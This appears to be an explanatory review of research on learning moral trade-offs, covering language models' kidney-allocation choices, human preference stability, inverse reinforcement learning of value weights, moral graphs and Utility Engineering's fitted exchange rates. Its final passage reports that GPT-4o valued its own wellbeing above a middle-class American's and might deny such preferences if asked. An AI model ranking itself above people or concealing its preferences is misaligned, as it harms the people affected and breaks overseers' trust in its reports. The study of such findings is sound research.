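Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o did not differ on the nine simple questions, but they did differ on trade-offs. Gemini almost always chose the 32-year-old with two dependents over the 18-year-old, and Llama always let one extra drink outweigh one extra dependent. GPT-4o never made either choice.

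### Eight patients in twenty-eight pairs

A second test used eight patient profiles, covering every combination of age (30 or 70), drinking habit (one drink a month or five a day) and health (no other major problems or skin cancer in remission). In an earlier study, 289 people had judged all 28 possible pairs of these profiles. Dickerson and colleagues ran each model through the same pairs 30 times.

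Every model agreed with people about the two best and the two worst profiles. This is weak evidence of shared trade-offs, because in 19 of the 28 pairs one patient is at least as good on every attribute. A model can get those pairs right using only which value of each attribute people prefer. The differences appeared in the other nine pairs, where each patient is better on at least one attribute. When two patients were equally healthy, people tended to favor the young heavy drinker over the old light drinker, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash favored the old light drinker. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the profiles as people did.

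DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 favored the younger patient whatever else differed, which the researchers compare to a lexicographic rule. People also put age first in most cases, but they might choose the older patient if the younger one both drank heavily and had had cancer.

The published win rates show that both models sometimes chose the older patient. If the younger patient had always won, the healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks would have won at most 43 percent of comparisons, by beating the three other old profiles. The actual rate was 47 percent for both models. The win rates imply that the models chose the younger patient in about 97 percent of the pairs that differed in age. In the table above, DeepSeek-R1 also chose a 32-year-old with two dependents over an 18-year-old in 35 percent of runs, so it doesn't always put age first.

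Even a perfect record of choosing the younger patient would not have proved that a model refuses to trade age for anything. Suppose a model adds 4 points for youth, 2 for light drinking and 1 for good health. It makes trade-offs, but the younger patient always wins because 4 is more than 2 and 1 together. If the points were 4, 3 and 2, the younger patient would win against someone with either of the other advantages but not against someone with both, which matches people's choices. To tell a large weight from a strict priority, researchers would have to shrink the age gap from 40 years to perhaps one or two and see whether the younger patient still won.

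The two tests also give conflicting estimates of GPT-4o's weights. In the first, 14 years of age outweighed two dependents, so one dependent was worth less than 7 years. One dependent outweighed one drink, so one drink was also worth less than 7 years, and five drinks less than 35. In the second test, GPT-4o favored a 70-year-old light drinker over a 30-year-old who had five drinks a day, so about five drinks outweighed 40 years. No fixed weights per year, per dependent and per drink fit all of these choices. GPT-4o may have treated five drinks a day as a sign of alcoholism, but the procedure also affected the models' choices. When the researchers removed earlier questions from the conversation, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched to putting age before drinking. Without those questions, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose whichever patient was labeled "Patient A" when the choice was between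 a young heavy drinker and an equally healthy old light drinker.

### Contested cases and the coin

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) wrote some kidney cases that nearly everyone would judge alike and others that would divide people. In one of the divisive cases, patient A would gain 10 years of life, has one elderly dependent and has waited five years for a kidney. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependents and has waited three years. The patients also differ in weight and in how many hours they could work after the transplant. People chose patient A 52.9 percent of the time.

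When Dickerson and colleagues gave models cases from this study, the models agreed with people on the easy ones and often took the minority side on the divisive ones, much as agreement fell on contested Reddit dilemmas. When people split 53 to 47, the minority answer is hardly a mistake. The models also tended to differ from people in the same ways, which is more telling. They gave more weight to years of life gained and to working hours, while people gave more to waiting time and obesity. People were willing to let child dependents or drinking habits make up for a record of serious crime, but the models often did not.

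Most of the models hardly ever chose to flip a coin when they had that option. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so more often than the others, but still much less often than people. In the first survey by McElfresh and colleagues, 62 people who had this option chose it in 275 of 930 answers, or about 30 percent. The models also rarely expressed indecision when the coin flip was replaced with statements such as "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information".

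A model could share people's average weights and still never choose to flip a coin, if it applies those weights with more confidence. But we would then learn as little about the weights from its answers as we do from single verdicts.

### Training on people's choices

Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller open-weight models on choices by 132 people. Each person had answered 40 questions about pairs of patients with randomly generated ages, drinking habits and numbers of dependents. The researchers trained the models on each person's first 30 answers (3,960 in total) and tested them on the last 10 (1,320 in total). They repeated the training with answers from another 132 people, who had the coin as a third option. The table shows the percentage of test answers each model predicted correctly.

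| Model | Two options, before training | Two options, after | With a coin, before training | With a coin, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-14B | 58.0 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.9 | 73.6 | 45.9 | 59.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.1 | 72.1 | 41.4 | 56.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 54.3 | 69.3 | 40.9 | 57.4 |
| Decision tree | – | 77.6 | – | 64.4 |
| Small neural network | – | 76.6 | – | 66.6 |

The scores before training are low, and larger models did little better. In a separate test on the same dataset, GPT-4o agreed with the human majority on age, drinking and dependents when each varied alone. But it predicted only 60.5 percent of people's answers when they chose between two options. Random patients usually differ in several attributes, so probably more than half of these pairs set one preference against another. Disagreement between people can't explain all of the errors, because other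 models reached 77 percent on these data. GPT-4o apparently gave the attributes different weights than people did.

Training must have taught Qwen-3-14B something about how people balance the attributes, because learning only that people prefer younger patients could not have raised it from 58 to 77 percent. Its verdict data were also better suited to learning this balance than Delphi's, since the stakes were numbers and varied independently.

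The result doesn't show which balance between patient features the model learned. The decision tree uses at most four yes-or-no tests for each prediction, so its predictions change in jumps, while the small neural network can fit smooth curves. All three models scored within a point of each other, a difference that chance could produce in 1,320 choices, yet the number of years of age that offsets one dependent could differ widely between them. Dickerson and colleagues report that training moved the models closer to people in how often they chose the lighter drinker and the patient with fewer dependents, but these rates are averages over many pairs. To measure the trade-off, someone would have to raise one patient's age in steps and compare the ages at which the trained model and people change their choice.

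The training data also pooled answers from 132 people without identifying who was answering, so the model could learn only a mixture of their rules. People's rules differed enough for this to matter. A separate small network fitted to 20 of each person's choices predicted 82.4 percent of that person's other 20 choices. Putting the same 20 choices into a language model's prompt was much less effective. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 60.5 to 57.2 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 58.5 to 64.2 percent.

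The models failed most clearly at predicting indecision. Before training, none of the four ever chose to flip a coin. Afterwards they did so quite often, but more than 60 percent of their flips were on questions that the person had answered decisively, and they missed more than 75 percent of people's flips. If people in this group flipped coins in 30 percent of answers, as in the first survey, a model that flipped at random would be wrong on 70 percent of its flips. The trained models may therefore have been only slightly better than random. Some of the error was unavoidable, because 26 of the 132 people never used the coin and the models couldn't identify them.

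### Whether people have weights to recover

All of this assumes that people have a trade-off rule for a model to learn. Boerstler and colleagues tested this assumption by asking people the same questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order in which patients and attributes appeared. People gave their usual answer more than 99 percent of the time on easy cases. In the larger of two studies, which had 52 people, they did so 86 to 88 percent of the time on the three divisive cases. Only five people answered every repeated question the same way each time.

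The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models on every possible pair of patients. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 79.6 percent of pairs, which at first sight seems only slightly higher than the 73.4 percent for models of two different people.

This comparison exaggerates the instability. A session provided about 60 answers, too few to determine a model precisely. When the researchers generated answers from a fixed lexicographic rule, models fitted to different sessions still gave the same answer on only 88.6 percent of pairs. So more than half of the 20-point shortfall appears even when the decision rule stays the same. The models compared across people were fitted to all of each person's sessions, which made them more precise and probably raised their agreement. The researchers conclude from the gap between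 79.6 and 88.6 percent that people changed their decision rules. But someone with constant weights who occasionally picked the wrong patient would also fall below 88.6 percent, because the generated answers contained no mistakes.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, looked for change in a larger group of 404 people over three to five sessions. People changed their answers to repeated questions 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the question. Models fitted to a person's separate sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were. The correlation was weak (−0.12), but there should be no such trend if people's weights stayed constant and their errors were random. For the 153 people with the least stable answers and models, a network trained on one session also made more errors as time passed, and this increase was clear for three of the four sessions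 tested. Some people's weights apparently drift within two weeks.

Asking people how they decide raises a different challenge. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about kidney allocation. Ten used thresholds or otherwise did not count every unit of an attribute equally. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Others thought waiting time mattered only once it reached about five years. Several ignored attributes they considered irrelevant, and some wanted to use certain attributes only to break ties. Four changed their opinions during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgments.

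A model that gives every dependent the same weight misdescribes someone who counts only the first. Still, participants' accounts may not accurately describe how they choose, for the same reason that a language model's explanation may not show what produced its verdict. Some of the thresholds also came from the interview. Participants had heard beforehand that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average, and some used that figure to decide when waiting time became important.

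### What a coin flip means

If indecision means only that two patients seem equally deserving, forcing a choice does little harm, because respondents pick at random and the errors cancel out over many questions. McElfresh and colleagues tested this by comparing the 62 people who could flip a coin with 60 who had to choose. The forced group chose the more popular patient in 83 percent of its answers. The coin group did so in 89 percent if one ignores the coin flips and 77 percent if one splits each flip evenly between the two patients, and neither figure matches the forced group's. If the two groups were otherwise alike, people would have chosen the more popular patient in about 71 percent of the cases where they flipped the coin, had they been forced to choose. Many of them leaned one way but did not think the difference should decide who got the kidney.

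The researchers give an example with two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker when they had to choose, but most flipped a coin when they were allowed to. A model trained on the forced choices would learn that one drink a week is enough to decide who gets the kidney, and could not learn that most people consider the difference too small for that.

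One model of this behavior gives the coin its own score. If d is how much more the respondent values patient A than patient B, the scores are d for A, −d for B and a constant λ for the coin. The probability of flipping the coin is then

P(coin) = exp(λ) / (exp(λ) + exp(d) + exp(−d)).

At λ = 1, a respondent flips the coin 58 percent of the time if they value the patients equally and 12 percent of the time if d = 3. The researchers also wrote versions in which people flip when both patients seem deserving, when neither does, when one is far more deserving, or when neither patient is better on every attribute.

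They fitted these models to the 106 people in the second survey who had flipped a coin at least once, using 20 answers from each. The small-difference model fitted 29 people best, and the model in which both patients seem deserving fitted 22 best. A neural network was best for 30 people, but for the typical person its predictions were worse than giving all three answers equal odds. The model based on conflict between attributes was not the best for anyone, which is surprising if indecision comes from conflicting values. However, this model is extreme, because even a slight disadvantage on one attribute counts as a conflict.

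Many of these classifications could be wrong because each person gave so few answers. The researchers also report that two of the indecision models predicted forced choices better than the standard logistic model, but this may be an artefact of the fitting. The researchers limited every weight to between −1 and 1, and those two models count the difference between patients twice, so they could represent stronger preferences than the standard model.

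### Modelling noise, thresholds and change

People with fixed weights can still give inconsistent answers. The logistic rule predicts that they will waver when two patients have nearly equal scores. Boerstler and colleagues found this pattern on divisive cases, where people's answers were more stable when their estimated scores for the two patients were further apart (a correlation of 0.54). People also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, which suggests that they found the choice difficult rather than that they were careless.

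Asking one person the same question repeatedly shows how often they choose each answer, which gives a share like the group shares in the honesty example. Under the logistic rule, someone who chooses patient A in 86 percent of sessions scores A about 1.8 higher than the other patient. Boerstler and colleagues point out that difficult cases are the most informative about where a person's decision changes but also get the least stable answers. A survey that asks about each difficult case only once will therefore treat many unstable answers as firm.

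Thresholds require a different rule. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, replace each weight with a curve learned from the person's choices. The probability of choosing patient x over patient y is

P = σ(Σ hᵢ(xᵢ) − Σ hᵢ(yᵢ)),

where σ is the logistic function and hᵢ is the curve for attribute i. If every curve is a straight line, this is the ordinary logistic model. A curve that jumps at one dependent and then stays flat describes somebody who cares only whether there are any. The method also lets one attribute change the curves for the others.

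For one real participant, the fitted curves suggested that the first dependent mattered much more than the second, and that years of life gained mattered only when the patient had no dependents. This person's exchange rate between dependents and years of life varies, but the curves still describe the trade-offs because they show what the person would give up in each situation.

The evidence that real people follow such curves is weaker than this example suggests. In one study, the new method and ordinary logistic regression both correctly predicted 90 percent of 15 people's choices. In another, with 40 people's choices, the new method was right 90 percent of the time and logistic regression 89 percent. Accuracy therefore gives almost no reason to prefer the curves to straight lines.

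The researchers also tested the method on simulated people whose rules they knew, where it scored 89 percent against 85 percent for logistic regression. One simulated person gave a patient one point for gaining more years of life than the other patient, one for having dependents and one for having waited more than six years, then added random noise. The learned curves showed the jumps at one dependent and at six years, but the logistic model did not. However, the method cannot represent the rule about years of life exactly, because that rule gives one point for any advantage, large or small, while differences along a curve add up.

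Change over time is the hardest of these problems to model. A model can give recent answers more weight, but that helps only if they are better evidence of what the person values. In the larger survey, Keswani and colleagues found that the participants whose repeated answers were most consistent, about half of the total, tended to rely on fewer attributes as the sessions went on. They may have grown tired and stopped reading the other attributes, in which case a model should follow their early answers, or they may have worked out what they cared about, in which case it should follow the later ones. Because the choices are the same either way, the researchers recommend asking people the reasons for their choices. They also suggest pointing out inconsistencies to people who keep giving inconsistent answers.

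## Learning value weights from behaviour and from people's own comparisons

The kidney surveys described patients in countable units, such as years and drinks. Many values have no such unit. Firefighters may care about acting professionally, but nothing measures how unprofessional it is to enter a burning building without the right equipment. Two papers from February 2026 address this in two steps. A learner first works out how far a course of action serves each value, then estimates how much weight a particular agent gives each one.

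### From scores to weights

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that an agent in situation s judges an action a by a weighted sum:

R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + w₂R₂(s, a) + … + wₘRₘ(s, a).

Here Rᵢ(s, a) is how much the action serves value i, and wᵢ is the weight this agent gives that value. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, and the score of a course of action is the sum of the scores of its steps. All agents use the same scores for each value, so they may disagree about how much comfort matters but not about which route is more comfortable.

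In the researchers' example, a driver gives travel time twice the weight of fuel. A short route through a congested city scores −1.8 on time and −2.0 on fuel, while a highway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. With weights of 2 and 1, the city route totals −5.6 and the highway −5.4, so the driver takes the highway even though it is slower. A lexicographic driver, who always put time first, would take the city route. The weights also depend on the units, since measuring fuel in units half as large would double the fuel scores and halve the weight needed to express the same preferences.

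The second stage uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent receives rewards and learns to collect as much reward as possible. The inverse method starts from the actions, assumes they were a good way to collect some unknown reward, and searches for that reward. Here only the weights are unknown. The algorithm picks initial weights, computes how an agent with those weights would act, and compares how often this simulated agent and the observed one take each action in each situation. It then adjusts the weights until the frequencies match.

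Observing behaviour isn't enough for the first stage, because if somebody always takes action a when b and c are also available, we learn nothing about whether b is better than c. Experts therefore compare pairs of courses of action on one value at a time, and express the strength of each comparison as a number between 0 and 1. This number is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores, so 0.73 means that the first course of action scores about 1 higher than the second. People would find it hard to give such numbers directly, so the researchers suggest asking for ratings on a scale and converting them. In the experiments, a program calculated the numbers from the true scores, without error.

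### Firefighters and drivers

The researchers tested the method on simulated agents whose weights they had chosen. In the first setting, the agent is a firefighter in a burning high-rise whose actions include evacuating people, containing the fire and preparing equipment. The two values are professionalism, which means following good practice, and proximity, which means saving as many lives as possible even in dangerous conditions. After 10,000 comparisons for each value, the learned scores ranked about 99 percent of random pairs in the same order as the true scores. The second stage recovered all six sets of weights to within 0.002. For example, it estimated weights of (0.4, 0.6) as (0.401, 0.601).

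The second setting is a map of 714 road segments from Shanghai. Drivers care about sustainability (measured by fuel use), comfort (measured by a discomfort cost that is higher on fast roads) and efficiency (measured by travel time). The learned drivers took the same routes as the original ones, apart from ties, but several of the learned weights were wrong. The table lists weights and scores in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency. The scores are negative costs, averaged over 1,000 trips by the original driver.

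| True weights | Learned weights | Average scores | Random route pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.33, 0.67) | (0.148, 0.405, 0.447) | −6.80, −8.99, −4.82 | 95.0% |
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.335, 0.351, 0.314) | −6.80, −8.99, −4.82 | 98.3% |
| (0.67, 0.33, 0) | (0.541, 0.318, 0.141) | −6.77, −9.06, −4.81 | 97.8% |
| (1, 0, 0) | (0.941, 0.004, 0.055) | −6.51, −10.12, −4.77 | 99.0% |

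The driver in the first row doesn't care about fuel at all, but the method gave fuel a weight of 0.148. It also weighted comfort almost as heavily as travel time, though the driver cared twice as much about time. Yet a driver with the learned weights averaged −6.80, −8.86 and −4.82, almost the same as the original driver. The researchers attribute the remaining differences to random starting points and ties.

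They attribute the wrong weights to fuel use and travel time, which tend to rise and fall together on this map. Suppose every road's fuel cost equalled its time cost, t. Weights of w₁ on fuel and w₃ on time would then contribute (w₁ + w₃)t, so only their sum would affect the driver's choices. The first three drivers in the table all give comfort a third of the weight and differ only in how they divide the rest between fuel and time. Their average scores are nearly identical, so it is hard to distinguish a driver who ignores fuel from one who ignores time.

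This can't be the whole explanation, because the learned weight on comfort is also too high in the first row. The simulated drivers always take the best route, and a small change in weights usually leaves the best route the same, so a range of weights fits their behaviour perfectly. The simulated firefighters choose better actions more often than worse ones, and these frequencies show how much better one action is than another. Majority labels and shares differed in the same way in the honesty example.

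The wrong weights would hardly matter in a navigation system for the same city, but they matter when fuel use and travel time no longer rise and fall together. Suppose a new road is as comfortable as the old one, takes one more unit of time and saves four units of fuel. The driver in the first row would refuse it, because it lowers their score by 0.67. With the learned weights, the score rises by 4 × 0.148 − 0.447, or about 0.15, so the system would take the new road. Anyone who read the learned weights would also wrongly conclude that this driver cares about sustainability. Finding the true weights would require choices between roads where the faster one doesn't also use less fuel.

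Even these results came under favorable conditions. The simulated agents were designed to choose by weighted sums, their weights stayed fixed while some people's change over time, and the algorithm knew what they would do in every situation instead of seeing only a sample of trips. The researchers write that it is still unclear how well the results would apply to real data.

### Groups with different weights

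*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to a society whose members weigh values differently. The extended method learns one shared set of scores and several sets of weights, one for each group of similar agents. Every agent compares pairs of courses of action on each value and overall. The answers record which course is better, or that the two are equal, but not by how much.

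The algorithm repeatedly assigns each agent to the group whose weights best predict that agent's overall preferences, then adjusts the scores and weights to fit the agents' answers better. Meanwhile, it learns how each group would act and asks agents about the resulting behaviour, because scores that fit old examples may fail on new ones.

In a smaller version of the firefighters setting, 15 agents held five sets of weights. The algorithm found four or five groups, whose weights reproduced 96.8 percent of the agents' preferences on held-out pairs. In a driving setting with the values of achievement, safety and comfort, 28 agents held 14 sets of weights. The algorithm found four to six groups, whose weights reproduced 90.8 percent of preferences. An existing method scored 92.2 percent in the firefighters setting and 89.0 percent in the driving setting.

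These percentages measure prediction accuracy, and the weights themselves are less certain. About five groups had to cover 14 sets of weights, so many agents must have been assigned weights that were not their own. The learned comfort scores agreed with the agents' own comparisons of comfort only 74.8 percent of the time, and a weight on a badly measured value is hard to interpret. In some runs, two groups had different preferences but behaved identically, so no one could have told them apart from their behaviour. Still, sorting agents into groups comes closer to each agent's own weights than pooling everyone, which is what the kidney study did.

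### Values with a fixed importance

Both papers give an agent the same weights in every situation. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) criticize a closely related assumption. They draw on metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral and other norms have in common, to argue that an agent with a single moral reward can treat an act as good in only one respect, whereas people recognize different kinds of reasons, such as a promise and a danger to life.

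Separate rewards for separate values solve part of this problem. But a system by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which Knoks and Slavkovik discuss, ranks the values in a fixed order of importance, and the right order may depend on the situation. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other situations a promise may matter more than somebody's welfare.

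A weighted sum can handle some of these reversals, because the same weights can let a child's life outweigh a dinner and a solemn promise outweigh a slight inconvenience. The criticism is therefore strongest against strict orderings. It also applies to fixed weights if the same amounts count differently in different contexts, as illegal crossings did in the Moral Machine data. Knoks and Slavkovik don't discuss the February papers, but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest weights that depend on context. Their example is a driver who generally puts efficiency first but favors sustainability in densely populated areas.

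Knoks and Slavkovik also discuss an example of inverse reinforcement learning, in which Noothigattu and colleagues learned rewards from demonstrations of Pac-Man where the player avoided eating ghosts. The learned rewards mix the aim of winning with a penalty for eating ghosts, so Knoks and Slavkovik object that there is no separate moral standard for judging the agent. Learning a separate score for each value avoids this mixture if the scores are accurate.

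### Agents that must follow ordered norms

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) takes a ranking of norms as given and tests whether agents follow it. The benchmark has 98 scenarios modelled on the trolley problem, in which a simulated robot moves around a grid. In one scenario, the robot can let a trolley kill five people, pull a lever so that the trolley kills three instead, or push a bystander into its path so that only the bystander dies.

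Each norm receives a score between 0 and 1, and the benchmark takes a weighted average. The lowest norm has a weight of 1, and each higher weight is

wᵢ₋₁ = (wᵢ + wᵢ₊₁ + … + wₖ + 1) / β,

where β is the smallest difference in a norm's score that should count, such as 0.01. If the norm against personally harming someone ranks above the norm of minimizing deaths, their weights are 200 and 1. Pushing the bystander then scores 0.8/201, or 0.004, while pulling the lever scores 0.997 and doing nothing scores 0.995.

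In this benchmark, a strict priority is a weighted sum with very unequal weights. Raising the probability of a push by one percentage point outweighs any number of deaths possible in the scenario. One drawback is that the lower-priority norm barely affects the total, since two extra deaths change it by only 0.002. Rosen and colleagues therefore also report the score for each norm.

The experiments used reinforcement-learning agents, not language models. In the classic lever scenario, under an ordering that puts human deaths first, an agent trained only to reach its goal scored 0.037, while an agent that acted at random scored 0.297. Subtracting a moral cost from the reward raised the score to 0.935, and did best in all 14 combinations of scenarios and norms in the main results. PPO-Lagrangian, a method designed to keep such costs below a limit, did worse than random behaviour in 13 of the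 14.

A high score can also be easy to get. In one self-sacrifice scenario, the best agent scored 0.996, but the random agent scored 0.955. The moral cost already contains the order of the norms, so even the best agents show only that they can follow priorities someone else set. Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that a strict order can't represent dilemmas in which two norms have equal force.

### Asking which value is wiser

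Researchers can also ask people how values relate in a particular situation. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) collects the answers in a moral graph. Each point is a value, and each arrow leads from one value to another that people consider wiser in a given context. In the paper's definition, a value is wiser if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the old one. The wiser value may clarify what was important about the old one, or balance it against other concerns.

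Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son won't do his homework, or one about what weapons the January 6 rioters used. GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider in its answer. If a participant replied with a slogan, GPT-4 asked what they had paid attention to in their own choices. It summarized the result on a "values card", a short list of things to attend to when choosing.

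GPT-4 also wrote stories about people who move from one value to another, and participants judged whether the person in each story had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the researchers added an arrow between the two values in the graph. They then ranked the values in each context with PageRank, an algorithm best known for ranking web pages. Being judged wiser than a highly ranked value raises a value's score more than being judged wiser than a low-ranked one.

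The 500 participants were representative of Americans in age, sex and political affiliation, and typically finished in 15 minutes. They produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows between them. About 89 percent felt well represented, and the same share thought their own value had a fair position in the graph, even if others had voted a different value wiser. On the abortion question, women who had considered an abortion most often named a value called "informed autonomy". As the researchers added more votes, this value rose to the top under PageRank but fell slightly in a simple count. They see this as evidence that the method can find expertise without choosing experts in advance, though the result covers only one value on one question.

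The researchers call the graph coherent, and it had just one small cycle. That is weaker evidence of coherence than it seems, because there were few chances for a cycle to form. If all 85 values are connected, 84 arrows can join them without a cycle, which leaves only 16 that could have completed one. The stories may also have influenced the votes, since the researchers had GPT-4 make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge the need for more work on how much a convincing story can sway people.

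A moral graph addresses the objection about context, because each arrow applies only in the kind of situation people were asked about. But it contains no quantities. People might agree that a value that balances honesty with tact is wiser than honesty alone, without settling how much hurt an honest remark may cause. Any such limit has to come from the wording of the card, which a model must interpret for itself.

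Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph to future work and proposed two ways to do it. One is to find the highest-ranked value for each context in a conversation and reward answers that follow it. The other is to train a reward model to prefer answers based on wiser values. For their demonstration, they instead prompted GPT-4 to look up suitable cards during a conversation about a child who didn't want to take Ritalin, and to base its advice on them. The survey results therefore show what people thought of the graph, and someone who approves of a set of values may still dislike the answers of a model trained on it.

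### Whether a few dimensions are enough

Learning real people's weights would require data, and it is unclear how much. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, an online forum post, argues that the task is feasible only if a small number of dimensions drive human values. It suggests that evolution compressed human motivation into a few channels, and that the inconsistency of people's values is what one would expect from such compression. To estimate the amount of data, the post uses a formula from Abbeel and Ng's work on inverse reinforcement learning:

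m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ).

Here m is the number of demonstrations, k is the number of dimensions, ε is the acceptable loss in performance, δ is the acceptable chance of failure, and γ sets how many steps ahead matter. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and a horizon of about 100 steps, 10 dimensions require about 120 million demonstrations, and 1,000 dimensions require about 21 billion.

The formula gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, but the post treats that number as necessary, so the calculation doesn't support the conclusion. With other kinds of data, far less can be enough. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if a value's score is a weighted sum of p known features, exact comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen courses of action can determine it completely. For 1,000 features, that is 1,001 courses of action. People can't give exact comparisons, but the result shows that the amount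 of data needed depends heavily on the questions researchers ask.

The formula also concerns how well a learner performs, not whether it finds the right weights. The learned drivers in Shanghai performed as well as the originals, but their weights were wrong even with only three dimensions. Using few dimensions reduces the data needed to imitate someone, but doesn't guarantee that their trade-offs can be learned from that data.

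The post cites findings that a few components inside language models account for most of the effect of preference training. One commenter objects that even if a model has a single direction for "elephant", nobody could explain elephants to an alien with a single number. In the two-stage method, having few values makes the weights easier to learn, but the scores for each value may still be complicated. Even in the simple simulations, the researchers used thousands of comparisons per value to learn the scores. Another objection in the comments, to the argument from evolution, is that a simple reward system in the brain can still produce complicated values, because what people learn also depends on their experience.

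The post proposes testing whether human values have about ten dimensions by checking whether predictions of people's choices improve much more slowly after about 150 comparisons. But such a plateau could have other causes. Delphi's accuracy also levelled off early, probably because most of its cases were easy. A survey that describes patients by three attributes can't reveal a respondent's other concerns, however many questions it asks. Inconsistent answers also limit accuracy. A better test would use difficult cases from many areas of life, and compare accuracy at the plateau with how often people give the same answer when asked again.

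## Fitting exchange rates to a language model's choices

People get tired after a few dozen questions about kidney patients, but a language model will answer tens of thousands. Researchers can show a model hundreds of outcomes two at a time, repeat each question, and estimate how much the model favors each outcome from how often it picks it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Utility Engineering* and concluded that large models have coherent values, with definite exchange rates between, for example, lives in different countries. Two studies from June 2026 tested this conclusion. One changed the task the model was doing when it chose, and the other made the outcomes gradually better or worse. In both, the models kept roughly the same ranking of outcomes but were much less consistent in the finer comparisons that exchange rates depend on.

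### From choices to utilities

Mazeika and colleagues used 500 short descriptions of possible events, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each question shows a model two of them and asks which it would prefer, and the model must answer "A" or "B". The researchers usually sampled ten answers per prompt. They also asked each question with the options swapped, because a model without a clear preference may always choose the option labelled A. Over both orders, always choosing A produces an even split, which the researchers interpret as indifference. However, averaging can also make a model look more consistent than its individual answers are.

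The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and asking about all of them would take a lot of compute. The researchers first ask about a random selection of pairs and estimate the outcomes' utilities from the answers. They then ask mainly about pairs of outcomes that have similar estimated utilities and have appeared in few questions so far, and estimate the utilities again.

The utilities come from a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It represents the utility of an outcome x as a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). A choice between x and y works like drawing one number from each curve and picking the outcome with the higher number, so

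P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Suppose receiving $10,000 has a mean of 1.4, receiving a kayak has a mean of 0.8, and both variances are 0.5. The means differ by 0.6 and the square root of the summed variances is 1, so the model should choose the money 73 percent of the time. If both variances were 2, the square root would be 2 and the model should choose the money only 62 percent of the time. The logistic rule works much the same way, except that it assumes the same amount of noise for every outcome.

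As in the honesty example, unanimous answers set only a limit on the distance between two utilities, so the distances come mostly from pairs on which the model gives mixed answers.

### How much the coherence tests show

Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to the choices of 23 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several sizes of Llama and Qwen. They sampled triples of outcomes and looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1 percent of triples, and smaller models produced them more often. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices better for larger models.

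The researchers ran two further tests of whether the utilities capture more than a ranking. In larger models, the utility of a gamble, such as a 50 percent chance of $100, was closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes than in smaller ones. The researchers also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

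The low rate of cycles is weaker evidence than it seems, because most triples drawn from such a varied list are easy to rank consistently. A respondent who sorted the 500 outcomes into ten equal levels, from wonderful to terrible, and tossed a coin between outcomes on the same level would produce cycles in only about 0.2 percent of triples, since a cycle requires all three outcomes to be on one level. This ranking would pass the test but would be too coarse to support an exchange rate between two similar goods. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), an October paper that still uses a Thurstonian model, sets a harder test by sampling triples of outcomes that are next to each other in the fitted ranking.

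### Reading exchange rates from log curves

To measure exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues wrote outcomes that describe N units of a good X, such as a number of lives in one country. They fitted a utility to each outcome as before and then drew a curve through the utilities for each good:

U(N) = a·ln(N) + b.

On this curve, every doubling of N adds the same amount of utility. The curve often fitted closely, and the researchers dropped goods for which it didn't. To find the exchange rate between two goods, they compared the quantities at which the goods' curves reach the same utility.

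Suppose the utility curve for N lives is 0.5·ln(N) + 1 in country X and 0.5·ln(N) in country Y. One life in X has a utility of 1. Lives in Y reach a utility of 1 when ln(N) is 2, which makes N about 7.4, so one life in X counts as much as about 7.4 lives in Y.

By this method, GPT-4o valued one life in Japan roughly as much as ten in the United States, and one atheist life as much as ten Christian lives. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues point out that the model might deny these preferences if asked directly.

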